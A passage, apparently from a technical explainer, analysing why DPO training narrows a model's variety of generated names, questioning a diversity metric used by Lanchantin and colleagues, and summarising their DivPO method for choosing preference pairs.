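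The measure probably exaggerates the effect, though. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 10,000 outputs and divided the number of different names by the number of valid outputs. If a model chose evenly among 1,000 names, 5,000 valid outputs would contain about 993 different names, or 0.20 per valid output, while 10,000 would contain practically all 1,000, or 0.10 per valid output. Doubling the share of valid outputs would halve the score even if the model chose names exactly as before.

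If some of the drop is real, the pairs themselves offer a possible cause. A valid output wins every comparison, so nothing in the loss limits its implicit reward, and common outputs win more often than rare ones. Assume that every output has an independent score and that the pairs come from the reference. Late in training, the upward push on a valid output is proportional to its frequency in the pairs and shrinks exponentially as its implicit reward grows. After long training, two valid outputs v and z then satisfy

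```
exp( implicit reward of v - implicit reward of z )  ->  pi_ref(v) / pi_ref(z)

policy(v) / policy(z)  ->  [ pi_ref(v) / pi_ref(z) ]^(1 + 1/beta)
```

At beta = 0.1, an output that started twice as common as another would end up 2,048 times as common, although both have the same reward. The effect should be much smaller in practice, because real training stops well before this limit and a network can learn the required format as a general pattern instead of separately for each output. Even so, DPO can favor the reference's modes in this way without a sharp target or any special role for the negative gradient.

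Online training would strengthen it, because an output that becomes more common also wins more of the next comparisons. Lanchantin and colleagues likewise point out that when a model's outputs become less varied, its training data do too. However, they compared online and offline DPO runs of different lengths, because they evaluated the model every 50 steps and selected a checkpoint by the share of valid outputs.

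Their own method, DivPO, keeps the DPO loss but chooses different pairs. In this task, most pairs label a rare valid output as better than a common valid one, and some contrast valid and invalid outputs to maintain quality. With beta at 0.1 and online training, DivPO produced up to 30% more variety than the starting model and up to 46% more than online DPO. The same loss had narrowed the model's choice of names before, but it widened that choice with the new pairs. Their labels favor rare outputs, so they imply a different reward and a more even target.
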